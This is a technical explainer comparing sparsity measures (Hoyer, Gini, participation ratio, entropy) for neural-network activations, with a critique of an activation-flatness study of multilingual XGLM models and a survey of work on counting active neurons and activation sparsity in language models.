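Small changes in the Hoyer measure are easier to judge when converted to an effective number of coordinates, which is about d × (1 − Hoyer)² when shares are based on absolute values. Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, put prefixes such as "You are a Math Expert." before prompts to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Hoyer measure of the hidden states in early and middle layers typically fell by 0.005 to 0.015. If it started near the Gaussian baseline, the prefix raised the effective number of coordinates by only 1 to 4 per cent.

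### Six requirements for a measure

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) set out six requirements for a sparsity measure and tested fifteen measures against them. The first four requirements go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality.

| Requirement | What it means for a layer |
|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving activation from a stronger neuron to a weaker one, without reversing their order, lowers the score |
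| Scaling | Multiplying every activation by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every neuron lowers the score, unless all were already equal |
| Cloning | Duplicating every neuron leaves the score unchanged |
| Bill Gates | Once a neuron is large enough, making it even larger raises the score |
| Babies | Adding silent neurons raises the score |

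Any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates. Moving a tenth of every other neuron's activation to the largest neuron is Robin Hood in reverse, so it raises the score. Dividing every activation by 0.9 then returns the other neurons to their original values and, by Scaling, leaves the score unchanged. Only the largest activation has grown, and the score has risen, as Bill Gates requires. Hurley and Rickard use a similar argument to show that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies.

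Only the Gini index met all six requirements, and the Hoyer measure failed only Cloning. Their results for these two, kurtosis and Shannon entropy were:

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hoyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kurtosis | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
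| Shannon entropy | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows make kurtosis and entropy look worse than they are. Hurley and Rickard define kurtosis without the factor d, which makes it the IPR. With that factor, uncentred kurtosis also meets Cloning and Babies and fails only Robin Hood.

The paper's entropy formula divides each squared activation by the total, so scaling the activations doesn't change it, but the table lists entropy as failing Scaling. The formula also rises as activity spreads out, while the requirements are written for a score that rises with concentration. Reversing the direction and correcting for width, for example with 1 − e^H/d, gives a score that meets every requirement except Robin Hood.

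PR and e^H both fail the Robin Hood criterion because they are computed from squared activations. Suppose three neurons have activations (10, 4, 0), and one unit moves from the second to the third to give (10, 3, 1). The activations are now more equal, and the Gini index falls from 0.48 to 0.43. But the total energy has dropped from 116 to 110, so the first neuron's share of it has risen from 86 to 91 per cent. PR therefore falls from 1.31 to 1.20 and e^H from 1.49 to 1.40, both indicating more concentration. Top-k energy, which was not among the fifteen measures, fails in the same way. If the unit that moves is energy instead of activation, PR and entropy respond correctly. The failure is therefore a defect only if the aim is to measure how activation, rather than energy, is distributed across neurons.

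### Layers of different widths

Comparing layers requires scaling the activations, because later layers often have larger ones. Jin and colleagues also report the average absolute activation. This measure halves if every activation halves, so they compare it only within the same model, layer and token position.

Cloning and Babies matter when the layers have different numbers of neurons. PR and e^H fail Cloning badly, since duplicating every neuron doubles them. The Hoyer measure also fails, but by much less. Duplication lowers it from 0.45 to 0.39 in the eight-neuron example, but by only about half a per cent in a layer of 3,072 neurons. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) argues that Cloning is not crucial for a sparseness measure, and Hurley and Rickard themselves call it arguable for some applications.

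A small correction repairs it anyway. The PQ Index, which Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, designed for deciding how many weights to remove from a network, includes the measure

1 − L1 ÷ (√d × L2)

This is the Hoyer measure multiplied by 1 − 1/√d. Diao and colleagues prove that it meets all six requirements, and *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists both it and the Gini index as meeting them. However, its maximum is slightly below 1 and depends on width.

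Pastor and colleagues report that the Gini index fails Cloning, but only because they use a variant that multiplies the usual index by d/(d + 1), where d is the number of neurons. The difference is negligible in a layer with thousands of neurons.

If 100 neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the participation ratio (PR) is 100 at any layer width, but the Gini index rises with width, from 0.967 in a layer of 3,072 neurons to 0.993 in one of 14,336. PR is therefore better for measuring how many neurons are active, and the Gini index for measuring how unevenly activity is distributed across all the neurons in the layer.

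### Signed activations

Hurley and Rickard apply all six requirements to absolute values. Two of them, Rising Tide and Robin Hood, make little sense for the raw activations of a gated FFN, which can be negative. Under Rising Tide, adding a constant to every activation should lower the Gini index, but adding 1 to each of (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (2, 2, 0, 0) and raises the index from 0 to 0.5. Robin Hood is about transfers from a stronger neuron to a weaker one, but moving one unit from an activation of 3 to one of −2 leaves 2 and −1, so both neurons become less active.

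Using absolute values removes the contradiction, but Rising Tide may still not be relevant to every layer. In a ReLU layer, it describes uniform background activity, which could realistically occur. In a SwiGLU layer, no obvious mechanism would add the same amount to the size of every positive and negative activation, so failing Rising Tide is a weaker objection to a measure there. Scaling, Cloning and Babies apply equally well with or without signs.

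### When the measures disagree

A measure that meets more requirements is not necessarily better for every purpose. For example, suppose layers A and B each have 100 neurons. In A, one neuron has an activation of 10 and the other 99 have an activation of 1. In B, 50 neurons have an activation of 1 and the other 50 have an activation of 0.

| Measure | A | B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
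| PR | 3.9 | 50 | A |
| e^H | 19.7 | 50 | A |
| Top-10% energy | 55% | 20% | A |
| Hoyer | 0.25 | 0.33 | B |
| Gini | 0.08 | 0.50 | B |

In A, one neuron is much larger than the rest, while half the neurons in B are silent. The large neuron in A holds 100 of the 199 units of energy, so A scores as highly concentrated on measures based on squares or fourth powers. But that neuron holds only 10 of the 109 units of absolute activation. The Lorenz curve of A stays close to the diagonal until the last neuron, while that of B is flat at zero until halfway, so the Gini index is higher for B. The Hoyer measure uses both the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares, and its result falls in between.

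The measures differ in how large the dominant neuron must be before A scores as more concentrated than B. It must be 3.5 times as large as the others under PR, 6.2 times under e^H, 12.2 times under the Hoyer measure and 103 times under the Gini index. In a wider layer, a huge activation can have almost no effect on the Gini index. If one of 3,072 neurons has an activation 100 times as large as the rest, PR is 1.7, but the Gini index is 0.03, which suggests almost perfect equality.

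The IPR has the opposite weakness. Hurley and Rickard scored lists of zeros and ones with increasing proportions of zeros, and found that the IPR rose steeply only when nearly every value was zero. Silencing half of 100 equally active neurons raises the IPR only from 0.01 to 0.02. Its reciprocal, PR, falls from 100 to 50, so the change is easy to see in a plot of PR.

The Gini index and entropy can also disagree in mixture-of-experts models, which replace a layer's single FFN with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measures how evenly the experts share the load. It notes that a few overloaded experts can produce a high Gini index but only moderate entropy if the others share the remaining load evenly. For instance, if 5 of 100 experts take half the load and the other 95 split the rest evenly, the Gini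 index is 0.45, while entropy is 82 per cent of its maximum. In the study's Qwen and Nemotron base models, both measures showed the load becoming much more uneven for Hebrew in the deepest layers.

### Summary of the measures

The fourth column of the table below shows each measure's sensitivity to outliers, given as how many times larger than the others the dominant neuron in layer A must be before A scores as more concentrated than layer B. A small number means high sensitivity. The last column describes what happens to each measure when a layer gets wider but its activations keep the same distribution. Low values of e^H and PR indicate concentration, as do high values of all the other measures.

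| Measure | Range for d neurons | Gaussian baseline | Size of outlier needed | Dependence on width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^H | 1 to d | 0.48d | 6.2 | Proportional to d |
| PR | 1 to d | 0.33d | 3.5 | Proportional to d |
| Kurtosis without centring | 1 to d | 3 | 3.5 | None, but the maximum is d |
| Top-5% energy | 5% to 100% | 28% | 2.6 | None |
| Top-10% energy | 10% to 100% | 44% | 3.7 | None |
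| Vinje and Gallant's S | 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 12.2 | Negligible in wide layers |
| Hoyer | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 12.2 | Slight |
| Gini | 0 to 1 − 1/d | 0.41 | 103 | None, but the maximum is 1 − 1/d |

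## Activation flatness in multilingual models

A multilingual language model might use the same neurons for every language or separate neurons for each. In *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024) looked for evidence in how peaked each layer's activations are, using a measure they devised called activation flatness. They interpret a low score as a sign that a few neurons dominate the layer, and a high score as a sign that many neurons have similar activations. The term is unrelated to flat minima, which are regions where a network's loss barely changes with its weights. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) relates those minima to sparse activations.

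### Models and data

The study covers four sizes of XGLM, a family of multilingual models introduced in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov et al., 2021). The models' FFNs have no gate and use GELU.

| Model | Layers | Length of FFN output | Depth of layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 564M | 24 | 1,024 | 83% |
| 1.7B | 24 | 2,048 | 83% |
| 2.9B | 48 | 2,048 | 42% |
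| 7.5B | 32 | 4,096 | 63% |

Bhattacharya and Bojar used translated sentences from four test sets of WMT, a regular machine-translation evaluation. Each set pairs English with Czech, French, German or Hindi. They fed each sentence to the model as a series of prefixes, each one word longer than the last, and for most analyses used the FFN vectors of each prefix's final subword. Tokens in XGLM cannot attend to later tokens, so a single pass over the whole sentence should give the same vectors at those positions.

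*Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (2023) calls the FFN's first sublayer "detectors" and its second sublayer "combinators". Detectors respond to patterns in the input, and combinators combine those responses to contribute to the next-token prediction. A detector is a neuron in the sense used so far, but a combinator "neuron" is one coordinate of the FFN's output. The architecture gives that output no privileged basis, so combinator flatness depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

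### Computing the score

The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale the layer's d activations so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1: sᵢ = (aᵢ − min) ÷ (max − min).
2. Average −sᵢ log₂ sᵢ over the neurons, counting the term as 0 when sᵢ is 0.
3. Add up the results for all prefixes.

The activations (3, −2, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) run from −2 to 3, a range of 5. The rescaled values are 1, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Their terms are 0, 0, 0.46, 0.44, 0.46 and three of 0.53, which add up to 2.96, so this prefix contributes 2.96/8 = 0.37 to the layer's score.

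The two neurons with the largest absolute activations, 3 and −2, contribute nothing to the total, while the three silent neurons contribute more than half of it. The silent neurons would add nothing to Shannon entropy.

### Results for XGLM

Detector flatness falls with depth in all four models. Plots of the 2.9B model's activations show fairly uniform activity in layers 1 and 27, but tall peaks at certain neurons in layers 45 and 48.

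Combinator flatness, by contrast, drops noticeably near layer 20 in every model and for every language, which Bhattacharya and Bojar interpret as more "focused" firing along specific dimensions. Layer 20 is close to the output in the two smallest models but before the midpoint of the 2.9B model, so the drop is hard to match to a single stage of processing.

The first combinator layer scores about 1,000 in the 2.9B model and about 2,000 in the 7.5B model in every language. Plotted over all prefixes, the activations of the 2.9B layer have one distinct peak that the 7.5B layer lacks. Bhattacharya and Bojar attribute this peak to neuron 218, whose activation varies most between prefixes, but they also report that neuron 1849 has the largest activation for every prefix in every language. They do not reconcile these statements. If neuron 1849 always has the largest activation, its rescaled activation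 is always 1, and it should form a peak at least as tall as any other.

Like neuron 1 in Table B, neuron 1849 is not evidence of specialisation, because it is at the top regardless of language or text. It may be an outlier dimension. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found that the largest outlier dimensions occur in all or most of the languages tested. However, Bhattacharya and Bojar do not give the size of neuron 1849's activation, and a neuron can have the largest activation every time without exceeding the rest by much.

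### Why flatness is not an entropy

Shannon entropy applies to shares that add up to 1, but the rescaled activations can add up to anything from 1 to d − 1. The term −s log₂ s is 0 at s = 0 and s = 1, and it peaks at 0.53 when s ≈ 0.37. The score is therefore highest when most activations lie a little over a third of the way from the smallest to the largest.

Five neurons are enough to show the consequences. The last column gives the effective number of neurons from the entropy of their energy shares:

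| Activations | Flatness | e^H |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Undefined | 5 |

Among five neurons, flatness is the same whether one is active or four are equally active. When all five are equally active, the largest and smallest activations are equal, so the rescaling divides zero by zero. Bhattacharya and Bojar state that similar activations produce a high score, but (100, 101, 102) scores the same as (0, 1, 2) because the score depends only on where activations fall between the smallest and the largest.

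Without its rescaling and averaging, the flatness formula is half of an unnormalised entropy that Hurley and Rickard tested, which met none of their six requirements. Rescaling makes flatness meet the Scaling requirement, and averaging over neurons makes it meet the Cloning requirement. It still fails Robin Hood. For example, moving two units from the first neuron to the second turns (10, 4, 0) into (8, 6, 0), which is more equal, but flatness falls from 0.18 to 0.10, indicating more concentration. It also fails Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every activation doesn't change the score.

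Another problem is that combinator values can be positive or negative, and the formula treats a large negative value as the bottom of the scale. The next table shows what happens in a layer with 2,048 coordinates (the width of the 2.9B model's FFN output) when all but one are independent Gaussian numbers. The size of the remaining coordinate is given in multiples of the others' standard deviation.

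| Size of the large coordinate | Flatness if it is positive | Flatness if it is negative | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large coordinate | 0.47 | 0.47 | 683 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 286 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 36 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

A positive coordinate of size 10 more than halves PR but slightly raises flatness. If a coordinate of size 20 changes from positive to negative between two layers, flatness falls by half even though the activity is just as concentrated.

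### Where a score of 2,000 could come from

No prefix can add more than 0.53 to a layer's score, so a score of 2,000 requires at least about 3,770 prefixes. Bhattacharya and Bojar do not report how many they used, but about 150 sentences of 25 words each would supply that many. Doubling the number of prefixes would roughly double every score, so scores from experiments with different numbers of prefixes are not comparable.

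The similarity of the scores across languages is harder to explain. A sentence and its translation often have different numbers of words, so the number of prefixes, and therefore the summed score, should differ between languages unless the experimenters equalised the number of prefixes.

The published values may be sums over neurons averaged over prefixes, rather than averages over neurons summed over prefixes. If so, vectors of independent Gaussian numbers would score about 960 at a width of 2,048 and about 1,930 at a width of 4,096, close to the reported 1,000 and 2,000. The difference between the 2.9B and 7.5B models would then come almost entirely from layer width. The match could be a coincidence, and the plots do show a peak in only one of the two layers. But until someone recomputes the scores per neuron and per prefix, the factor of two is weak evidence that the 2.9B layer is more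 peaked.

### What survives and what would repair it

Comparisons between layers of the same type within one model are more reliable. These layers have the same width and process the same prefixes, so differences in width or prefixes cannot explain the drop near layer 20 or the downward trend in the detectors. The shape of the activations must therefore change, and the plots of the 2.9B model suggest that they become more peaked. Flatness cannot show how much more peaked they become, or whether this happens because one coordinate grows or because many others become less active.

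The detector trend also depends on whether the recorded values come from before or after GELU. The 2023 paper used values after GELU, while the 2024 paper describes the detectors' output as then passing through the nonlinear function. Flatness works better on values from after GELU, because most of them lie near the bottom of the scale, and in that case growth in a few activations does lower the score. The difference between the two options can be large. A layer of 8,192 independent Gaussian values has a flatness of about 0.47 per prefix, and applying ReLU, a rough stand-in for GELU, reduces this to about 0.19.

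The simplest fix is to replace the rescaled activations with energy shares, compute e^H ÷ d for each prefix, and average over prefixes. The result ranges from 1/d to 1, is about 0.48 for a Gaussian vector of any large width, and does not depend on signs or the number of prefixes.

To measure how activation is spread across neurons, the shares must belong to neurons as well as add up to 1. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) normalises a layer's values, sorts them into histogram bins and computes the entropy of the bins' shares. These shares add up to 1, but they belong to bins, so the entropy measures how varied the values are. A layer with one active neuron out of five, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a layer with four, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, because in each case four fifths of the values fall into one bin and one fifth into another. In the paper's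 main experiments on a mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this entropy had almost no correlation (−0.06) with whether the model answered correctly.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) gives each neuron a share using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each activation and divides by the total. This distinguishes one active neuron from four, but the result depends on the scale of the activations. The effective number of neurons is 4.5 for (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and 1.0 for (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), whereas energy shares give 1 for both.

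None of these repairs would remove the influence of a coordinate like neuron 1849, which is the largest for every prefix. Removing it would require dividing each coordinate by its typical size, as Berkes and colleagues did with firing rates.

### Activation frequency

Bhattacharya and Bojar use activation frequency as a second measure to compare how sparse the layers are. A neuron's activation frequency is the share of prefixes for which its activation is not zero. They calculate the average and standard deviation of this frequency over all the neurons in each layer.

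For detectors, the average stays close to 1 except near the output, where it drops, most of all for English, French and German. The standard deviation rises near both the input and the output. The paper concludes that the first and last layers have much sparser activations than the middle ones.

GELU produces an average activation frequency close to 1 because its output is almost never exactly zero. With the usual formula in single-precision arithmetic, negative results round to zero only for inputs below about −5.5. If activations are counted after GELU, a falling frequency therefore indicates that more neurons receive extremely negative inputs. It does not measure how many neurons are strongly active, because an output of −0.0001 counts as much as an output of 5.

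The count is even harder to interpret for combinators. No nonlinear function follows the second linear map, and a sum of thousands of weighted activations is almost never exactly zero. Any substantial departure from 1 would require a threshold or rounding step, which the definition does not include.

The standard deviation is not a reliable sign of sparsity either. If each neuron were active for a different 1 per cent of the prefixes, all the frequencies would be 0.01 and the standard deviation would be 0, which Bhattacharya and Bojar would interpret as a dense layer. When the average is 0.99, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.10, so the small values in the middle layers are partly a result of the average being close to 1.

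Counting only positive activations would be more informative. *Sharing Matters* (2024) treats a neuron as inactive if its value is zero or below. GELU never changes the sign of its input, so this threshold gives the same count as ReLU would for the same inputs.

### Czech was not a training language

Bhattacharya and Bojar see greater combinator sparsity in the activation frequencies for Czech and Hindi than in those for English, French and German. They suggest that XGLM learned to use only some of its combinators for languages with little training data, and that oversampling these languages does not make the model better at generating text in them.

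The XGLM models that Bhattacharya and Bojar used were probably not deliberately trained on Czech, though some Czech text may have slipped into the training data. The 2023 paper puts the Czech training data at 8,616 million tokens, but that figure comes from a table by Lin and colleagues that covers a corpus of 134 languages. Lin and colleagues selected 30 of those languages to train XGLM, and the list in the model card for Hugging Face's *XGLM-2.9B* does not include Czech. According to *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), only a separate 4.5B version covers all 134 languages, and Bhattacharya and Bojar did not use it.

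Hindi was a minor training language. Oversampling raised its share of the data from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent, but English still made up 33 per cent.

If the combinators become peaked near layer 20 even for a language outside the training set, language-specific neurons are probably not the cause. The pattern could come from neurons that respond to features common to many languages, or from coordinates that are large for any input.

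### Do the same neurons respond to every language?

Activations become peaked at similar layer depths in every language, so Bhattacharya and Bojar used two more measures to test whether the same neurons are responsible.

The first method measures the distance between representations. For every prefix in one language, it finds the prefix in the translation with the most similar vector, then adds up these smallest distances over the sentence. A small total is taken as a sign that the layer is multilingual. The total for detectors falls with depth in every model except the 7.5B one. In the 2.9B model, the total for combinators falls towards the middle layers and then rises again.

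The second measure adds up each neuron's activations over all prefixes, ranks the neurons by this sum, and computes the correlation between the rankings for two languages. For detectors, the correlation is high in the early and middle layers and declines in larger models.

Most models' detectors become more multilingual with depth when measured by distance, but the early detectors are the most multilingual when measured by rank correlation. The paper's conclusion agrees with the rank correlations and describes the last detectors as language-specific.

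Each measure has a weakness that could explain the conflict. An ordinary distance halves when every activation halves, so it can fall merely because a layer's activations are smaller. Rank correlation compares sums over many prefixes, so it will be high if each neuron has a stable average level, even if the neuron does not respond to meaning. The early and middle detectors correlate strongly even when Bhattacharya and Bojar compare different sets of English sentences. They interpret this as shallow processing that ignores meaning, but neurons with stable average levels would produce the same result.

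A model can also have both shared and specialised neurons. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) selected 2,000 language-specific neurons for each of six languages in three of the same XGLM models, and no two languages shared more than 93 of them.

### An unusually deep model

The 2.9B model has layers of the same width as the 1.7B model but twice as many. Lin and colleagues chose this shape based on an analysis of the best balance between depth and width, and expected it to make training more efficient. A 7.5B model designed the same way did not converge, so they returned to the standard GPT-3 shape.

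Bhattacharya and Bojar find that the 2.9B model's combinators behave differently from those of the other models. They suspect that the extra layers harm its text generation, a problem they call "overlayerization", but they did not measure generation quality. They also cite work in which the 2.9B model translated better than larger XGLM models after fine-tuning, and they suggest that flatter activations might be easier to adapt. The flatness scores do not directly support either idea, particularly if layer width accounts for much of the difference between the 2.9B and 7.5B models.

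### Limits and later work

Bhattacharya and Bojar acknowledge that their results may not apply to models other than XGLM, and that a few languages and test sets cannot represent linguistic diversity. They add that recorded activations give an incomplete picture, which probing tasks or attention matrices could extend. (Probing tasks test what information a simple classifier can extract from a model's activations.)

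Later papers, including *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), cite the study, but no one appears to have repeated the flatness measurement on XGLM or a more recent model.

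## Counting active neurons

The active fraction is the share of a layer's neurons that are active for a given input. In the example (3, −2, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0), it is 5/8. It equals the effective number of order 0 divided by the layer's width, and it ignores the size of the active neurons' activations. Many papers report the share of zeros instead, under the name "activation sparsity".

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens for which it is active. The average firing rate across neurons equals the average active fraction across tokens, because both are the number of non-zero entries in the table of activations divided by the total number of entries. *SparSEEty* (2026), a study of security leaks in systems that skip inactive neurons, reports average firing rates of 1.48 to 25.65 per cent in various models with ReLU or squared ReLU, so these are also the models' average active fractions.

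The average doesn't show whether neurons are selective. It is 25 per cent both in Table A above, where each neuron fires for a different input, and in Table B, where one neuron fires for every input. Counting the neurons that fire at least once distinguishes the tables, since four do in A and only one does in B.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, made both counts in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer:

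| Layer | Active for an average token | Active at least once in 512 tokens | Active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers have similar active fractions, but in the first layer the same small group of neurons fires repeatedly. Dividing the first column by the last shows that a neuron in use fires for about 31 per cent of tokens in the first layer and 3 per cent in the last. The first layer is therefore closer to Table B and the last to Table A.

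### Exact zeros depend on the nonlinear function

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained three image classifiers with GELU, then replaced it with ReLU and trained for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but the share of zeros changed enormously:

| Model | Negative inputs to GELU | Zeros with GELU | Zeros with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
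| MLP | 63.2% | 2.6% | 70.4% |
| ResNet | 58.3% | 8.0% | 57.8% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.5% | 1.5% | 74.0% |

When ReLU replaced GELU in MaxViT-Tiny, the share of negative inputs barely changed. GELU had already turned most of them into small numbers, and ReLU turned them into zeros. If only exact zeros count as inactive, the share of active neurons fell from 98.5 per cent to 26 per cent, although the model was doing almost the same computation.

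Language models behave similarly. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SiLU has almost no sparsity, but fine-tuning it with ReLU makes about 80 per cent of its activations zero. In this case, however, the converted model performed worse than the models it was compared with.

### Choosing a threshold

In models whose activations are not exactly zero, the experimenter must decide how small an activation must be for the neuron to count as inactive. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold on the absolute value. Another is a threshold set at some share of the layer's largest activation. A third is to rank the neurons by absolute activation and count how many of the top ones are needed to reach a given share of the layer's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute activations.

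The table applies these rules to the eight-neuron example, then doubles its largest activation from 3 to 6, and finally halves all the original activations:

| Rule for counting a neuron as active | Original | Largest doubled | All halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| At least 30% of the largest | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Among the largest neurons that make up 80% of the L1 norm | 4 | 3 | 4 |

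A fixed threshold is unsuitable for comparing layers whose activations differ in scale. Counting by share of the maximum activation solves that problem but makes the count depend on the single largest activation. Counting by share of the norm is less sensitive to that activation but still affected by it.

*Spark Transformer* (2025) uses another rule, a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of the vector. If the values are independent and Gaussian, a threshold of the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations selects roughly the top 5 per cent. This takes little compute because it needs no sorting. But a very large activation raises the standard deviation, which can push the threshold above nearly all the other activations.

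The share-of-norm rule also has a Gaussian baseline, in which values larger in magnitude than t standard deviations hold a share e^(−t²/2) of the L1 norm. Keeping 90 per cent of the norm sets the threshold t to 0.46 and removes 35 per cent of the coordinates. Keeping 80 per cent sets t to 0.67 and removes half of them. The removed half holds only 7 per cent of the energy, so many coordinates can be removable even when the activations have no special structure.

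### The largest cut that leaves performance intact

A threshold can also be chosen by its effect on the model's performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set small activations to zero and measure what they call critical sparsity, the highest share of zeros at which a model retains at least 99 per cent of its original performance.

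They used the share-of-norm rule, which they call top-p, with the same share p in every layer. For each p, they recorded the average share of zeros and the accuracy on nine tasks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge. On the smallest model of each family, keeping a fixed number of neurons gave almost the same trade-off between zeros and accuracy, while the share-of-maximum rule did worse in some settings.

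The table gives the critical sparsity of the FFN activations in pretrained models:

| Family | Critical sparsity, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 50%, 59%, 69%, 74% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 44%, 50%, 52% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 47%, 50%, 71%, 61%, 72%, 66% |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, although Qwen2.5 shows that size is not the only factor. Tolerance also depends on which vector contains the zeros. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, critical sparsity is 74 per cent for the activations, 53 per cent for the gate values and 51 per cent for the FFN's input.

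Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, raises critical sparsity from 74 to 84 per cent in the largest Gemma model but lowers it from 71 to 60 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Critical sparsity also varies by task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, it is 51 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 83 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

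Critical sparsity measures how much damage a model can tolerate, which depends only partly on how concentrated its activations are. Two models with identical distributions of activations could have different critical sparsities if one had more redundant neurons. A value near 50 per cent, as in Llama, is unremarkable given the Gaussian baseline. Because the procedure applies one value of p throughout the network and evaluates the whole model, its result can't be used to compare individual layers or tokens. An experimenter can compare those by fixing p and counting the active neurons for each. When Szatkowski and colleagues did this, the middle layers of different models gave similar counts, but a few layers of the largest Gemma model were outliers. They attribute these to extremely large activations that dominate the norm.

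### From 911 active neurons to 29

Critical sparsity concerns models that learned to use all their neurons. Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, instead trained models in which some activations are exactly zero from the start. Their main model has 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and 5,632 neurons per layer, and uses ReLU in the gate. In some runs, they added an L1 penalty to the training loss, a small coefficient times the average absolute activation. The penalty pushes activations to zero unless they help predict the text.

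| Gate function | Penalty coefficient | Average active neurons | Active fraction | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | None | 5,632 | 100% | 47.1% |
| ReLU | None | 911 | 16% | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 0.5% | 46.2% |

Even without a penalty, the ReLU model uses far fewer neurons than the 50 per cent expected from a random gate. The paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", but 911 active neurons imply 84 per cent zeros. The mild penalty removes 97 per cent of the remaining activity, lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raises prediction loss by 2 per cent. Raising the coefficient to 3 × 10⁻⁵ lowers accuracy to 44.8 per cent. At 10⁻⁴, the average falls below one active neuron per layer, but a few tokens activate several hundred.

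Larger models needed fewer neurons. With the mild penalty, the average fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion. These models have different numbers of layers but the same layer width, so the active fraction fell as well.

#### Differences between layers

Cetin and colleagues used about a million tokens to compare the number of active neurons across layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the mild penalty. The first two layers have the fewest active neurons. The average then rises to a hump in the first half of the network, peaking around layer 6, before falling again. They note that this agrees with earlier work placing much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval at these depths.

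However, the position of the hump depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, the peak is around layer 13, and with the strongest penalty there are two peaks, one near the second layer and one in the last. The hump moves so far that it probably doesn't mark a fixed stage of processing. The pattern also differs between architectures. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022), an early study of ReLU transformers, found that the first and last few layers tended to be more active than the middle ones in both the language model T5 and an image model.

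The averages also hide large differences between tokens. Within a layer, the maximum number of active neurons for a token is often more than ten times the average. These maxima follow no clear pattern from layer to layer, so a layer with a low average can still have tokens that activate hundreds of neurons.

#### Differences between tokens

The common tokens with the fewest active neurons are mostly fragments of web addresses, such as "doi", "nlm", "gov" and "nih", or the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The text that follows them is easy to predict. The common tokens with the most active neurons include "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring", which carry more information about the passage. The first tokens of a sequence activate far more neurons than later ones, and the number drops quickly with position.

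Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model uses more computation on informative tokens and on positions with little preceding context. The examples fit this explanation, but they are only the six most extreme tokens at each end of the ranking. A stronger test would compare the number of active neurons with the model's uncertainty about the next token across the whole dataset, controlling for position and word frequency.

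#### Neurons that never fire

In the model with the mild penalty, over 30 per cent of neurons were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a training step of about a million tokens. Dead neurons lower the active fraction without making the remaining neurons more selective.

Cetin and colleagues repeatedly added noise to the weights of neurons that had stopped firing, which revived nearly all of them. The average number of active neurons stayed at 29, so the active fraction alone would not have shown the change. Accuracy rose slightly, to 46.6 per cent. With the same amount of activity spread across more neurons, each working neuron fired less often on average.

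### How zeros appear during training

A randomly initialised ReLU layer starts with about half its neurons inactive, because their inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative. Li and colleagues found that the active fraction in T5-Base fell during training to an average of 2.7 per cent, ranging from 1.1 to 12.0 per cent across layers. In the first layer, about 93.5 per cent of neurons fired for less than a tenth of tokens, but every neuron fired at least occasionally, so the low active fraction did not mean that most neurons had died.

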